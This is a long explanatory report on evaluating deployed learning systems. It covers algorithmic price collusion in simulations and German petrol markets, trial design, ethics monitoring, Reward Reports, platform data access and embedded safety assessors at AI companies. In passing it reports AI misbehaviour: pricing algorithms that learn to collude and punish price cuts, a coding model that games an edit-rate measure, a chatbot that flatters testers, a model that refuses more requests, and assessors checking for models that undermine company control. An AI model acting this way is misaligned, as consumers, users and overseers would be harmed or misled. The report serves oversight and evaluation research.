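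Two comparisons support this interpretation. Algorithms that can't remember past prices can't react to a price cut, so they shouldn't collude, and their profit gain was small. Algorithms that put little weight on future profit shouldn't collude either. With a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain was 0.16, and rounding to the 15 available prices could account for as much as 0.12 of that.

### Petrol stations in Germany

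In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for such an effect in a real market. German petrol stations must report every price change to a public authority, and learning-based pricing software became widely available to them around 2017. The researchers had every station's prices from 2016 to 2018 but no record of which stations had bought the software.

The draft *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) inferred which stations had adopted pricing software from sudden changes in how they set prices. It used three measures: the number of price changes a day, their average size, and the speed of reaction to a rival's change. For each station and measure, a statistical test found the week that best divided the data into before and after. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if two of its three break dates fell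 within four weeks of each other, as they did at about 30 percent of stations. Some stations will meet this rule by chance, but chance breaks should be spread over the whole period, and most of the breaks that met the rule fell in mid-2017, when the software became available.

A simple comparison of adopters with other stations could mislead, because stations with better managers might both buy software and earn higher margins. The team therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects adoption but should have no other influence on margins. Their instrument was the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, on the reasoning that some brands help their stations to install new technology. With $Z = 1$ for stations whose brand helps and $Z = 0$ for the rest, the simplest version of the estimate is

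$$\frac{E[\text{margin} \mid Z=1] - E[\text{margin} \mid Z=0]}{E[\text{adoption} \mid Z=1] - E[\text{adoption} \mid Z=0]}$$

If a brand's help raised adoption from 10 to 60 percent of its stations and average margins by 0.4 cents, the estimated effect of adoption on a station's margin would be 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 cents. The method fails if brands that helped their stations adopt also changed something else at the same time, such as their overall pricing strategy. Estimates that used local broadband quality as the instrument showed a similar pattern and were somewhat larger, which makes it less likely that such a change explains the result.

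The 2021 draft estimated an average gain of 0.8 cents a litre, or 9 percent. The gain depended on local competition:

| Local market | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | +3.2 cents a litre (38%) |

If the software raised margins only by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. They did not, which suggests that the software weakened competition between stations.

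This pattern has been more consistent than the exact numbers. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarize the journal's accepted version, which used four measures of pricing behaviour. It classed about 20 percent of stations as adopters and put the average gain at 15 percent. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 percent if all of them adopted. The description of a talk by Ershov at the marketing research institute MSI (2024) puts that last increase at 30 percent.

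The study cannot show that algorithms learned to collude, because the researchers did not observe what kind of algorithm any station used. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations bought software from one company, a2i Systems. Rivals with the same supplier might charge similar prices because their programs share a design or data, even if neither program has learned to punish price cuts. Simple fixed rules could also discourage undercutting if they match a rival's cuts immediately.

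In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, which would fit a slow learning process. Stations in these markets also became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. The faster reaction is partly a result of the method, which used reaction speed as one of the signs of adoption. The method does not explain the difference between cuts and rises, so that difference is better evidence of a change in competition.

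*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) uses Swedish data that record which algorithm each station used and when. Only a handful of stations used AI. Their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. Fixed rules were very common, and in markets with two stations, algorithms reacted to price cuts faster than people did. There were too few AI stations to overturn the German result, but the comparison shows that a fast reaction alone does not indicate a learning algorithm.

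### Poor exploration and slow learning

Critics of the simulations argue that the high prices may come from too little exploration. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, cites work by Abada and Lambin and by den Boer and colleagues showing that this can produce prices that only look collusive. An algorithm may try a low price while its rival is still choosing at random, earn little, and so underestimate that price's profitability. If exploration fades before it tries that price again, it never learns that undercutting has become profitable.

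The forced price cuts are a good answer for the original simulations, because undercutting lost money in them. Calvano and colleagues found a similar pattern when they made the cut last five periods. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues), they argue that the dispute partly reflects different ways of exploring. Their algorithms try prices at random, while some critics' algorithms explore mechanically, and the paper maintains that random exploration leads to genuine collusion.

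Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, found that it is difficult for all sellers to reach high profits when their learning settings differ, as those of independent firms probably would. High profits returned when the researchers gave an algorithm a second objective and had it model its rivals' behaviour.

Learning time is the harder objection for Q-learning. At one price change an hour, roughly the average in the German data, 850,000 periods would take 97 years. Newer algorithms are much faster, but the evidence that they collude is weaker:

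| Sellers | Periods | Time at one price an hour | Profit gain | Response to undercutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Q-learning algorithms (Calvano and colleagues) | About 850,000 | 97 years | 0.7 to 0.9 | Cuts almost always lose money |
| Two soft actor-critic algorithms (Frick) | 50,000 | 6 years | About 0.3 | 36% of cuts lose money |
| Two proximal policy optimization algorithms (Frick) | About 5,000 | 7 months | Above 0.8 | No punishment; prices stay high regardless |
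| Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 (Lee) | 200 | 8 days | 0.79 | Not tested by forced cuts |

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used soft actor-critic, which replaces the table with neural networks, so each observation also improves the estimates for similar prices. Frick presents the 36 percent as evidence that fast algorithms can learn to collude. But after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, 41 percent of cuts already lost money. A seller near the competitive price gains little from a cut even if nobody punishes it. The average profit gain of 0.3 is also below the 0.4 sellers would get by choosing prices at random. Some individual runs did combine high prices with punishment, so the study shows that fast collusion is possible, but not that it is typical.

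Frick's simulations of proximal policy optimization, another neural-network method, support the critics more directly. The algorithm reached high profits quickly without learning to punish rivals, so a rival could have undercut it safely. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that the same method generally settled closer to competitive prices than Q-learning did, and that high prices were less likely in markets with a mixture of algorithms. The conflicting results suggest that the choice of method alone is a poor predictor of how an algorithm will behave in a particular market.

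Language models avoid the long period of random pricing. Lee had four of them set prices in a market with four sellers. The models were told to maximize long-run profit and given a record of the last 20 rounds. When all four sellers used the same model, the profit gain was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. GPT sellers made no gain because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. A profit gain near or below zero can therefore result from either competitive prices or excessively high ones, so evaluators should report prices alongside it.

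These results resolve the objection about time but not the one about punishment. In mixed markets that had settled, Gemini kept prices high and cut its price in response to new undercutting only about one time in five. The sellers that charged slightly less earned more. Lee used each provider's cheapest model with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum, so stronger models may behave differently.

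Firms could instead train their software before they use it. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing trained algorithms with new partners. The profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. People can also counteract what an algorithm has learned. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) offered a trained, collusive algorithm to participants in a laboratory market with 300 people. Between 45 and 86 percent accepted it, depending on the round and on whether they could override its prices. By the last game, prices were lower than among people who had no algorithm, because participants undercut the algorithm or overrode its prices.

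None of the reinforcement learning simulations explains the timing in Germany. Software that sets one price an hour goes through about 8,800 periods in a year, far fewer than Q-learning or soft actor-critic needed in the simulations. The German software may have learned more efficiently or started with prior training, or margins may have risen for a reason other than learned punishment.

### The data that would settle a real case

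An investigator first needs to know which firms use which software, when they adopted it, and whether it keeps learning from live sales. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*, note that this information is rarely available. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software, which would also show how often local rivals share a supplier. The census should record what data the supplier combines across clients and how often staff override the recommended price.

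Calculating the profit-gain index requires sales volumes, costs and an estimate of how customers respond to prices, in addition to the prices themselves. The index can be sensitive to that estimate. In the earlier example, if competitive profit were 24 instead of 20, the same observed profit of 28 would give an index of 0.67 instead of 0.8.

To find out why prices are high, investigators could run copies of the firms' software in a simulated market and force price cuts, as Calvano and colleagues suggest. They would need the versions that competed, with their learned state intact, because the experiment with new partners showed that coordination is mostly specific to the pair that learned together. They would also need logs of past inputs and prices to check that the simulation reproduces what happened. Varying the size and length of the cuts would help distinguish punishment from ordinary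 price matching.

A field experiment would be more convincing. An authority could work with a software supplier to stop the software receiving rivals' prices in randomly chosen towns. If margins fell there, the software's reactions to rivals were probably helping to keep prices up. The trial should run for well over a year because German margins rose slowly. If average margins vary between towns with a standard deviation of 3 cents, then by the usual rule for sample size, each group would need about 14 towns to detect a change of 3.2 cents and 225 to detect a change of 0.8 cents.

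## Dividing the work between machine learning researchers and social scientists

Most evaluations of deployed learning systems need both machine learning researchers and social scientists. Machine learning researchers design the algorithm, log its decisions and build simulators. Social scientists define and measure outcomes, design comparisons that isolate the system's effects, run fieldwork, and know how institutions such as clinics and schools work. For example, an investigation into whether pricing software weakens competition between petrol stations would need people who can rerun the software and people who understand how the stations compete.

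Machine learning researchers and social scientists each tend to miss problems the other group would notice. Ronald Robertson observes that computer scientists often neglect theory, while social scientists often lack the technical skills to collect the digital records that could test their theories. A survey specialist might have noticed that an item in the SAHELI survey measured babies' weight instead of mothers' knowledge of it. A software engineer might have stopped the HeartSteps database from overwriting data the algorithm had used. PEARL and the Taipei tutoring trial drew on both kinds of expertise, but many teams have only one.

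*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, reports interviews with 16 practitioners who measure how access to language models changes human performance. The practitioners discussed 16 studies, all but one of them randomized trials. Twelve teams included experts in the subject, such as biologists, but only eight included social scientists. The median study had 110 participants. With two equal groups, a study of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.54 standard deviations or more, over three times the gain in Taipei. Only one practitioner worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how companies run their own trials.

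### Measuring concepts and studying feedback

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a social science measurement problem. Social scientists have spent decades measuring abstract and disputed concepts, such as democracy and ideology. Their method, which also suits other machine learning systems, keeps the definition of a concept separate from the tool that measures it. For a mathematics tutor, the four levels might look like this:

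| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by "engagement" with mathematics |
| Systematized concept | Choosing to practise more than the teacher requires |
| Measurement instrument | A program that counts serious attempts at optional problems |
| Measurement | One pupil made seven such attempts in May |

Machine learning researchers often go straight from a background concept to an instrument for measuring it, without stating how they define the concept. Anyone who wants to challenge the definition must first work it out from the code. If the definition is explicit, a teacher, for example, can object that keen pupils practise on paper, where the program can't count their work.

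Different people are needed to find errors in the definition of a concept and errors in the instrument that measures it. Wallach and colleagues give the example of measuring text that demeans social groups. People with disabilities might point out that the definition leaves out text calling them "inspirational", while an auditor might find a bug that omits one kind of demeaning text from the total.

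Nathan Matias, who leads the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, makes a different case for joint work. In *Humans and algorithms work together* (2023), he asks how societies can govern algorithms that keep changing in response to people. An engineer who tests only the algorithm can miss how people will react. *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* (Matias and Wright, 2022) describes how, in 2012, Instagram restricted searches for content about self-harm and eating disorders, and people who promoted this content adapted and became more popular.

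A field experiment can test for such reactions. In an interview with the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Matias discussed a study that began with the 70 volunteer moderators of a Reddit news forum with 13 million subscribers. The moderators wanted to encourage readers to fact-check unreliable articles, but feared that the extra activity would lead Reddit's algorithm to promote those articles. According to Matias and Wright, the experiment found ways to keep the algorithm from promoting harmful content without changing the software. Neither a laboratory study of readers nor a test of the ranking code alone could have shown whether encouraging fact-checking would promote the articles.

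### Where the two sides disagree

Developers who find a better algorithm halfway through a trial usually want to use it, while the people analysing the trial want the treatment to stay the same. Suppose the old version of a tutor would raise exam scores by 0.10 standard deviations over a term and the new one by 0.30. If everyone in the treatment group switches halfway through, the trial might find a gain of about 0.20, which is a fair estimate of the mixture's effect but not of either version's. The result is harder to interpret when some participants switch before others, or when nobody knows about the switch. A practitioner in the RAND study noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests although its name had not changed.

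A second disagreement concerns who benefits. The algorithm in the tooth-brushing app Oralytics had the goal of maximizing total expected reward over all $N$ participants and $T$ decisions, as Trella and colleagues set out:

$$E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{i,t}\right]$$

With a goal of this form, one person's gain can cancel another's loss. If an exercise app adds 300 daily steps for 90 percent of its users and cuts 400 for the least active 10 percent, the average rises by 230. A developer might call that a success, while a public health researcher might call it a failure because the least active people had the most to gain. The team has to use the programme's purpose to decide how much weight each group deserves, because more data can't settle that. Measuring the effect on the least active tenth as precisely as the overall average would also take about ten times as many participants.

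The two groups also differ over preregistration. Machine learning teams improve systems by trying many versions, so a plan they register may look obsolete within months. But without a plan, they can choose the version and the outcome that happened to look best. A reasonable compromise is to let developers experiment freely with one set of users, then register a single comparison and run it on new users.

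### A joint protocol

The protocol below gives each step a lead and keeps the developers involved without letting them judge their own system.

| Step | Who leads | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree on the causal chain | Social scientists and the partner organization | Identify which links the algorithm can observe |
| 2. Register the plan | Social scientists | Draft the rules for changing the algorithm |
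| 3. Collect outcomes | Field staff who don't know participants' groups | Log decisions, versions and faults |
| 4. Interview people | Social scientists | Search the logs for problems that people report |
| 5. Analyse the data | Independent analysts | Explain the logs |
| 6. Publish | Independent analysts | Check for factual errors and confidential details |

A diagram of the causal chain can help social scientists choose what to measure and machine learning researchers decide which variables the algorithm needs, so it has less to learn from scarce data. Gazi and colleagues show an early diagram for the fifth deployment of HeartSteps. It links walking suggestions to people's daily commitment to being active and to their use of the app. If both groups rely on the same diagram, a mistake in it would affect both the system and its evaluation, so someone outside the team should examine it.

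The registered plan should state what will happen if the algorithm changes. Gazi and colleagues warn that unplanned changes can invalidate a clinical trial, but some changes are unavoidable. A plan might include these rules:

| Change | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Planned learning | Weekly update from new data | Continue, and save every version |
| Repair | The algorithm reads the wrong time of day | Fix it at once, record who was affected, and keep them in the main analysis |
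| Supplier's update | A new version of the underlying language model | Record the date, and report results before and after it |
| Redesign | A new reward or type of message | Wait for the next trial, or test it separately on new participants |
| Safety measure | A lower limit on messages | Apply it at once, and analyse everyone as assigned |

Practitioners in the RAND study also want suppliers to keep a fixed version available for the length of a trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) has a checklist of 33 guidelines for the rest of the plan, drawing on medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering.

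People who collect outcomes should not know who received the system, because knowing may change how they grade or question participants. Participants themselves usually know whether they are using a chatbot, and their expectations can affect how they perform. This is less of a problem in trials of messages, since people can't easily tell whether an algorithm or a random draw chose the message they received. Interviewers should ask about outcomes before they ask about the system, because answers about the system may reveal the participant's group.

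Some people in the comparison group will use AI anyway. Practitioners suggested an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit this without penalty and researchers can exclude their data. The amnesty is a good idea, but the main analysis should still follow intention to treat and count these people in the comparison group. Researchers can use the admissions in a secondary analysis.

Interviews can uncover effects that nobody thought to measure. If a problem affects 5 percent of users, 30 interviews with randomly chosen users have a 79 percent chance of including at least one affected person, and 60 interviews have a 95 percent chance. The team should also interview people who stopped using the system and people who work alongside it, such as teachers or nurses. Interviews can't show how common an effect is or whether the system caused it. If several pupils say they have stopped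 asking their teacher for help, the team should add a question about this to the next survey of both groups.

The analysts should be independent of the developers because even a registered plan leaves some choices open, such as how to treat missing data. They can write and test their code on data with scrambled group labels, then run it once with the real labels. They still need the developers' help, because misinterpreting the logged probabilities could bias every weighted estimate.

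Researchers and companies have to agree to publish before they see the results. Three of the 16 studies in the RAND interviews were unlikely to be published because of commercial or security concerns. If 100 companies tested systems that have no effect and published only statistically significant gains, two or three would publish, and all of their results would be wrong. One practitioner noted that a contract can guarantee publishing rights, although Paskov and colleagues add that researchers who depend on a developer may be unable to negotiate those rights. A fair contract could give the company 30 days to remove confidential details but no power to block the paper.

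### Ethics review and safety monitoring

An ethics review board, called an institutional review board in the United States, examines a study before it begins. It considers whether the risks are reasonable, whether participants will understand what they are agreeing to, and how the team will protect their data. During the trial, a data and safety monitoring board of independent experts reviews the accumulating data, often by group, and can recommend that the team change or stop the study.

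Both boards have a harder job when an algorithm changes the treatment during the trial. The ethics board cannot inspect the policy that participants will receive in week eight, because it doesn't exist yet. Trella and colleagues point out that a team can fully validate an online algorithm only after the trial has ended. The board can instead approve limits on what any version may do. For Oralytics, the team set a minimum and a maximum number of prompts, and staff checked the numbers every day. The minimum matters because people get no benefit from an algorithm that stops sending prompts. If an action could have serious side effects, as a drug dose could, the limits should also depend on the patient's current condition. The consent form should explain that the treatment will change and describe these limits.

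Old data can hide a new problem from the monitoring board. If 1 percent of participants report distress each week for ten weeks, and a policy update then raises this to 3 percent for two weeks, the average weekly rate over the whole trial is only 1.3 percent. The board should therefore also see recent results and results for each policy version. Frequent reviews also make false alarms more likely. If a board tests for a difference at five evenly spaced reviews and uses a threshold of p < 0.05 each time, it has about a 14 percent chance of finding one when none exists. Trials therefore usually set stricter thresholds for early reviews.

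The board also needs a member who can interpret the algorithm's logs, and the software teams need to agree on who will tell the board about faults. As more people joined Oralytics, requests for app data exceeded a per-minute limit, and the algorithm could not determine one participant's current state. The algorithm's developers had to coordinate the repair with the team that ran the central controller. Trella and colleagues recommend agreeing on these responsibilities before a trial begins.

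### Partner organizations and affected people

The organization that runs a programme often knows which outcomes matter and which measures will fail in practice. ARMMAN's staff, for example, saw that SAHELI's reward treated a week of listening as equally valuable for every mother. But the organization's funding may depend on the programme's success, so it should help choose the outcomes and leave the analysis to others.

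The people affected by a system may want to measure different outcomes than the organization that runs it. Matias and Wright give the example of Chicago's Strategic Subjects List, an algorithm that ranked people for police attention. The police described it as a way to improve community support, but it gave priority to people who already had more contact with the police, and the resulting patrols produced more contacts for its next update. A team that measured only how well the list predicted police contact could have mistaken the effect of this loop for accuracy. Residents could have asked the team to measure other outcomes, such as wrongful stops. The city ended the programme in 2020 after lawsuits, critical research and public pressure.

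*How public involvement can improve the science of AI* (Matias and Price, 2025) argues that people with direct experience of a system can improve an evaluation's design, data and interpretation. *The Data are Clear* (Price, HRDAG, 2025) describes a project in which hundreds of volunteers read complaints against the Chicago police. The volunteers found that official summaries often understated the complaints, for instance by labelling an alleged sexual assault as an improper search. A model trained on the official labels would have repeated these errors. The volunteers also noticed many complaints that the police had failed to respond to reports of missing people, which led to a separate investigation.

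This is good evidence that outsiders can find errors that an institution has missed or hidden. It doesn't show that involving the public always makes measurements more accurate, since nobody ran the same project without volunteers. A few representatives may also disagree with most of the people they represent. Teams can reduce that risk by involving people at several points. For example, a British study of software for lung scans placed one patient representative on its management group and another on its steering committee, according to its protocol, *Determining the impact of an artificial intelligence tool*. The study also held workshops with people from across the country.

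### The case against heavy joint evaluation

Joint evaluation is slow and expensive, and the system may have changed before the results arrive. Paskov and colleagues acknowledge that a rigorous study of long tasks can take months or years. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, published lessons from a researcher who ran a trial in the summer of 2025 on whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. The researcher concluded that such studies often don't fit commercial release cycles. Alicea and McCormick (2026), in *AI is rapidly changing education and research needs to keep up*, make a similar complaint about traditional trials of teaching tools. They recommend building evidence in stages, starting with how a tool works and then testing whether it is effective.

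The objection is strongest against a long trial of a single version. It is weaker against a trial of a whole updating process, such as Cursor's, because the result stays relevant for as long as the process is in use. Matias and Wright's distinction between context-specific and general knowledge also helps answer the objection. Monitoring provides the context-specific knowledge that a company needs to fix a current fault, while slower studies are better suited to general questions, such as whether frequent messages make people stop responding.

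Teams can avoid some of the cost. A practitioner in the RAND study pointed out that companies often release products in phases anyway. If a company chooses at random which schools or cities come first, the release also serves as an experiment. Teams can also reuse exams, surveys and data systems from one version to the next.

Waiting for evidence also has drawbacks. According to the University of Cambridge, Matias and the psychologist Amy Orben argued in *Science* in 2025 that technology companies underfund safety research and then cite the lack of evidence to resist regulation. They proposed a standard of "minimum viable evidence", under which researchers would start testing remedies before they had proved the harm. Panels of affected people or experts could set the standard, and it would be lower for companies that obstruct research. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* adds that people who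 are being harmed lose trust in scientists who tell them to wait.

A lower standard is also risky, because a hasty remedy can backfire, as Instagram's did. The proposal is more convincing when the remedy is tested in a randomized experiment. If removing a feature for a random half of users improves their sleep, that is evidence that the feature was harming sleep and that removing it helps.

How much evaluation is worthwhile depends on the possible harm and the number of users. A \$500,000 trial costs 5 cents per person for a service with 10 million users, but \$500 per person for a clinic's app with 1,000. A clinic that cannot afford its own trial could share one with other clinics that use the same software, or choose a system that someone else has tested on similar patients and monitor it for problems.

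## Documentation, outside access and legal duties after deployment

A clinic that relies on someone else's trial of a learning system needs to know whether the system it buys still works as it did in the trial. Usually only the developer knows what has changed. The clinic can learn about changes when the developer keeps a public record, when outsiders can inspect the system, or when the law requires the developer to report to a regulator.

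### Reward Reports

Developers often write a model card, a short document that covers a model's intended uses and test results. Gilbert and colleagues argue that even a new card for every version would be inadequate for a system that keeps learning. Model cards don't cover why the developers chose a learning algorithm over a fixed rule, or what evidence would change their minds. Effects can also build up over several updates, and a company can replace the model behind an app without users noticing.

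Their alternative is the Reward Report, which has six sections. The last column below is a specimen for the exercise-message app, with invented details.

| Section | What it records | Specimen entry |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact | A group of clinics, since 1 March; the app team's email address |
| Optimization intent | The goal, the reward, other measures to watch, and known failures | Goal: more walking over six months. Reward: relative change in steps in the 24 hours after a message. Also watched: notifications turned off, days without step data. Known failure: training ignores days without data |
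| Institutional interface | Whose work the system takes over, whom it affects, and how they can object | Replaces some of the nurses' phone calls. Patients can pause messages or ask for a nurse |
| Implementation | How the algorithm, reward and data work | Contextual bandit, retrained weekly on everyone's data; ignores effects on later days |
| Evaluation | Tests before launch and evidence from live use | Off-policy estimate from last year's log; holdout group without messages; steps and blood pressure after six months |
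| System maintenance | When the team revises the report, what triggers an early revision, and a changelog | Every three months, or at once if a measure crosses its alarm limit or the patients' panel asks for an audit |

Gilbert and colleagues regard the changelog as the main difference from other documentation. Each entry gives the date of an update, the reason for it and what the team learned. The app's changelog might contain these entries:

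| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Launch. We expect messages to help most in the first month |
| 14 May | Days without step data are 3.5 points more common than in the holdout group. Learning frozen |
| 2 June | Some patients were taking off their devices after repeated messages. Days without data now count as a small loss. Learning resumed |
| 1 September | The gap has fallen to 0.5 points. Average gain in steps is smaller than we reported in May, because the earlier figure left out those days |

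A clinic that read only a description of the September version would not learn that the figures from May were too high.

The template covers performance, safety standards and unexpected behaviour, but has no separate field for a comparator or for an outcome measured independently of the reward. A developer could therefore fill in every field without showing that anyone is better off. The specimen includes a holdout group and blood pressure readings because an evaluator would want them, and the template should have a field for each.

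### The report on BlenderBot 3

The main worked example covers BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve using public feedback. Gilbert and colleagues compiled the report from Meta's published documents, with help from the chatbot's designers.

The report collects facts that a reader would otherwise have to find in several places. Users could give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and choose a reason for a dislike. Meta used a classifier to identify people giving hostile or misleading feedback, so that it could keep their conversations out of the training data. Paid testers agreed with 70 percent of users' likes and 79 percent of their dislikes. But for disliked replies from the smaller version of the chatbot, testers more often gave the reason as off topic, while users more often gave it as rude. Testers hired before a launch are therefore an imperfect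 substitute for users.

The gaps in the report are just as useful. Meta had said it would retrain the model, but not when, or how much weight it would give users' feedback compared with the paid testers' labels. Users had no direct way to contest the chatbot's behaviour beyond rating individual replies. The section on how to measure the reward is blank. Even the reward is unclear, since one section lists users' votes as a performance measure and another describes the reward as minimizing safety risks. Some measures of success were still undecided as of September 2022, according to the report.

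An outsider can expose such gaps but can't fill them, because only the developer knows why it made its choices. This limits what volunteers can do for systems whose owners don't take part.

There is little public evidence that companies have adopted Reward Reports. Gilbert's team included the other published examples in the paper as demonstrations. They cover the game-playing program MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and a traffic-control project called Flow. The team's project page links to a template and a public repository but lists no company that uses them. Some companies may keep similar records privately, but those don't help a clinic choosing a supplier.

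### The Facebook and Instagram election studies

Outside researchers can learn more if a company lets them run an experiment on its system. In the largest collaboration of this kind, academics led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker worked with Meta's own researchers to study Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In one experiment, they assigned more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform to either the usual algorithmic feed or a chronological one for three months. Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not change detectably.

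To limit Meta's influence on the project, the academics took no payment from the company, the team registered its analyses in advance, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the papers. But Meta kept the raw data, and its staff did the work that required access to it.

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison was the project's independent observer. He judged the research rigorous, but wrote in *Science* that the academics had "independence by permission" and that the project should not be a model for later ones. Outsiders do not know everything a company records, and the company has little reason to tell them, so they can't ask for all the data they might need.

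Researchers also need to know when the algorithm changes. Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that Facebook had introduced emergency measures around the election, which reduced untrustworthy news in the ordinary feed. The comparison group therefore had an unusual version of the algorithm for part of the experiment. The original team stood by its conclusions.

Suppose untrustworthy sources supply 5 percent of the news in the normal algorithmic feed, 3 percent in the emergency version of that feed and 4 percent in the chronological feed. An experiment during the emergency would show that the algorithm reduces the share of untrustworthy news by one percentage point, although the normal algorithm raises it by one. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the two feeds fair, but the result applies only to the algorithm running at the time. A dated public changelog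 would have let readers match each week of the experiment to the measures in force.

### Data access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers obtain internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so researchers no longer depend entirely on companies' willingness to share it. They can use the data to study "systemic risks", which include harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health, children and mental well-being. The detailed rules for this access took effect on 29 October 2025.

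A researcher proposes a project to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organization, is independent of commercial interests, discloses the project's funding and can protect the data. If it approves the project, the coordinator in the country where the platform is based orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask for changes to the request if it does not have the data or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. Researchers must make their results public free of charge.

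The data can include what the algorithm recommended to people and the results of the platform's own A/B tests. With those results, an outsider could check whether a change that raised engagement also made more people turn off notifications. Separately, researchers can use data that is already public on the platform. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to this public data.

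Article 40 does not let researchers run new experiments, so if a platform never kept a holdout group, they may not be able to tell from its records what would have happened without the algorithm. The law also doesn't cover tutoring programs or clinics' messaging apps, however large their effects on users.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers of the most capable AI models have recently begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a team from METR "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require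 redactions in categories defined beforehand, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

An evaluator can still disagree with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on anything redacted, which lets readers tell when they are missing evidence.

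OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their tasks are narrower than "embedded" might suggest:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will look for models that try to undermine the company's control over them, and check whether anyone would notice.
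- METR plans to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed.
- Transluce has six weeks to review how well internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward gaming.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety.

Transluce, which is assessing OpenAI, appears to face stricter limits on publication than Anthropic's assessor does. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the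 OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can report publicly which requests for access OpenAI declined.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further restriction on Apollo. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

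In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say these arrangements fall well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, noted that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to make the assessments deeper, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance.

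The criticism about conversations matters to anyone looking for reward gaming. Cursor's engineers were tracking the edit rate, so they noticed that their model was avoiding edits. An outsider who had every log but could not talk to the engineers might not know which of thousands of measures to check.

Even with unlimited access, assessors would lack much of what they need to evaluate real-world outcomes. OpenAI's first assessments concern how models behave during training and internal use. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate concerns, but its three priority areas are also internal: monitoring of AI agents, security controls and model alignment. An assessor could find that a chatbot had learned to flatter its testers but still not know whether a year of flattery had harmed its users.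 Finding out would require a holdout group or a long trial with real users, and none of the four tasks at OpenAI includes either.

The assessors also cannot force a company to act. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that the assessors' work may achieve little if it carries little weight in the company's decisions. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

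### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

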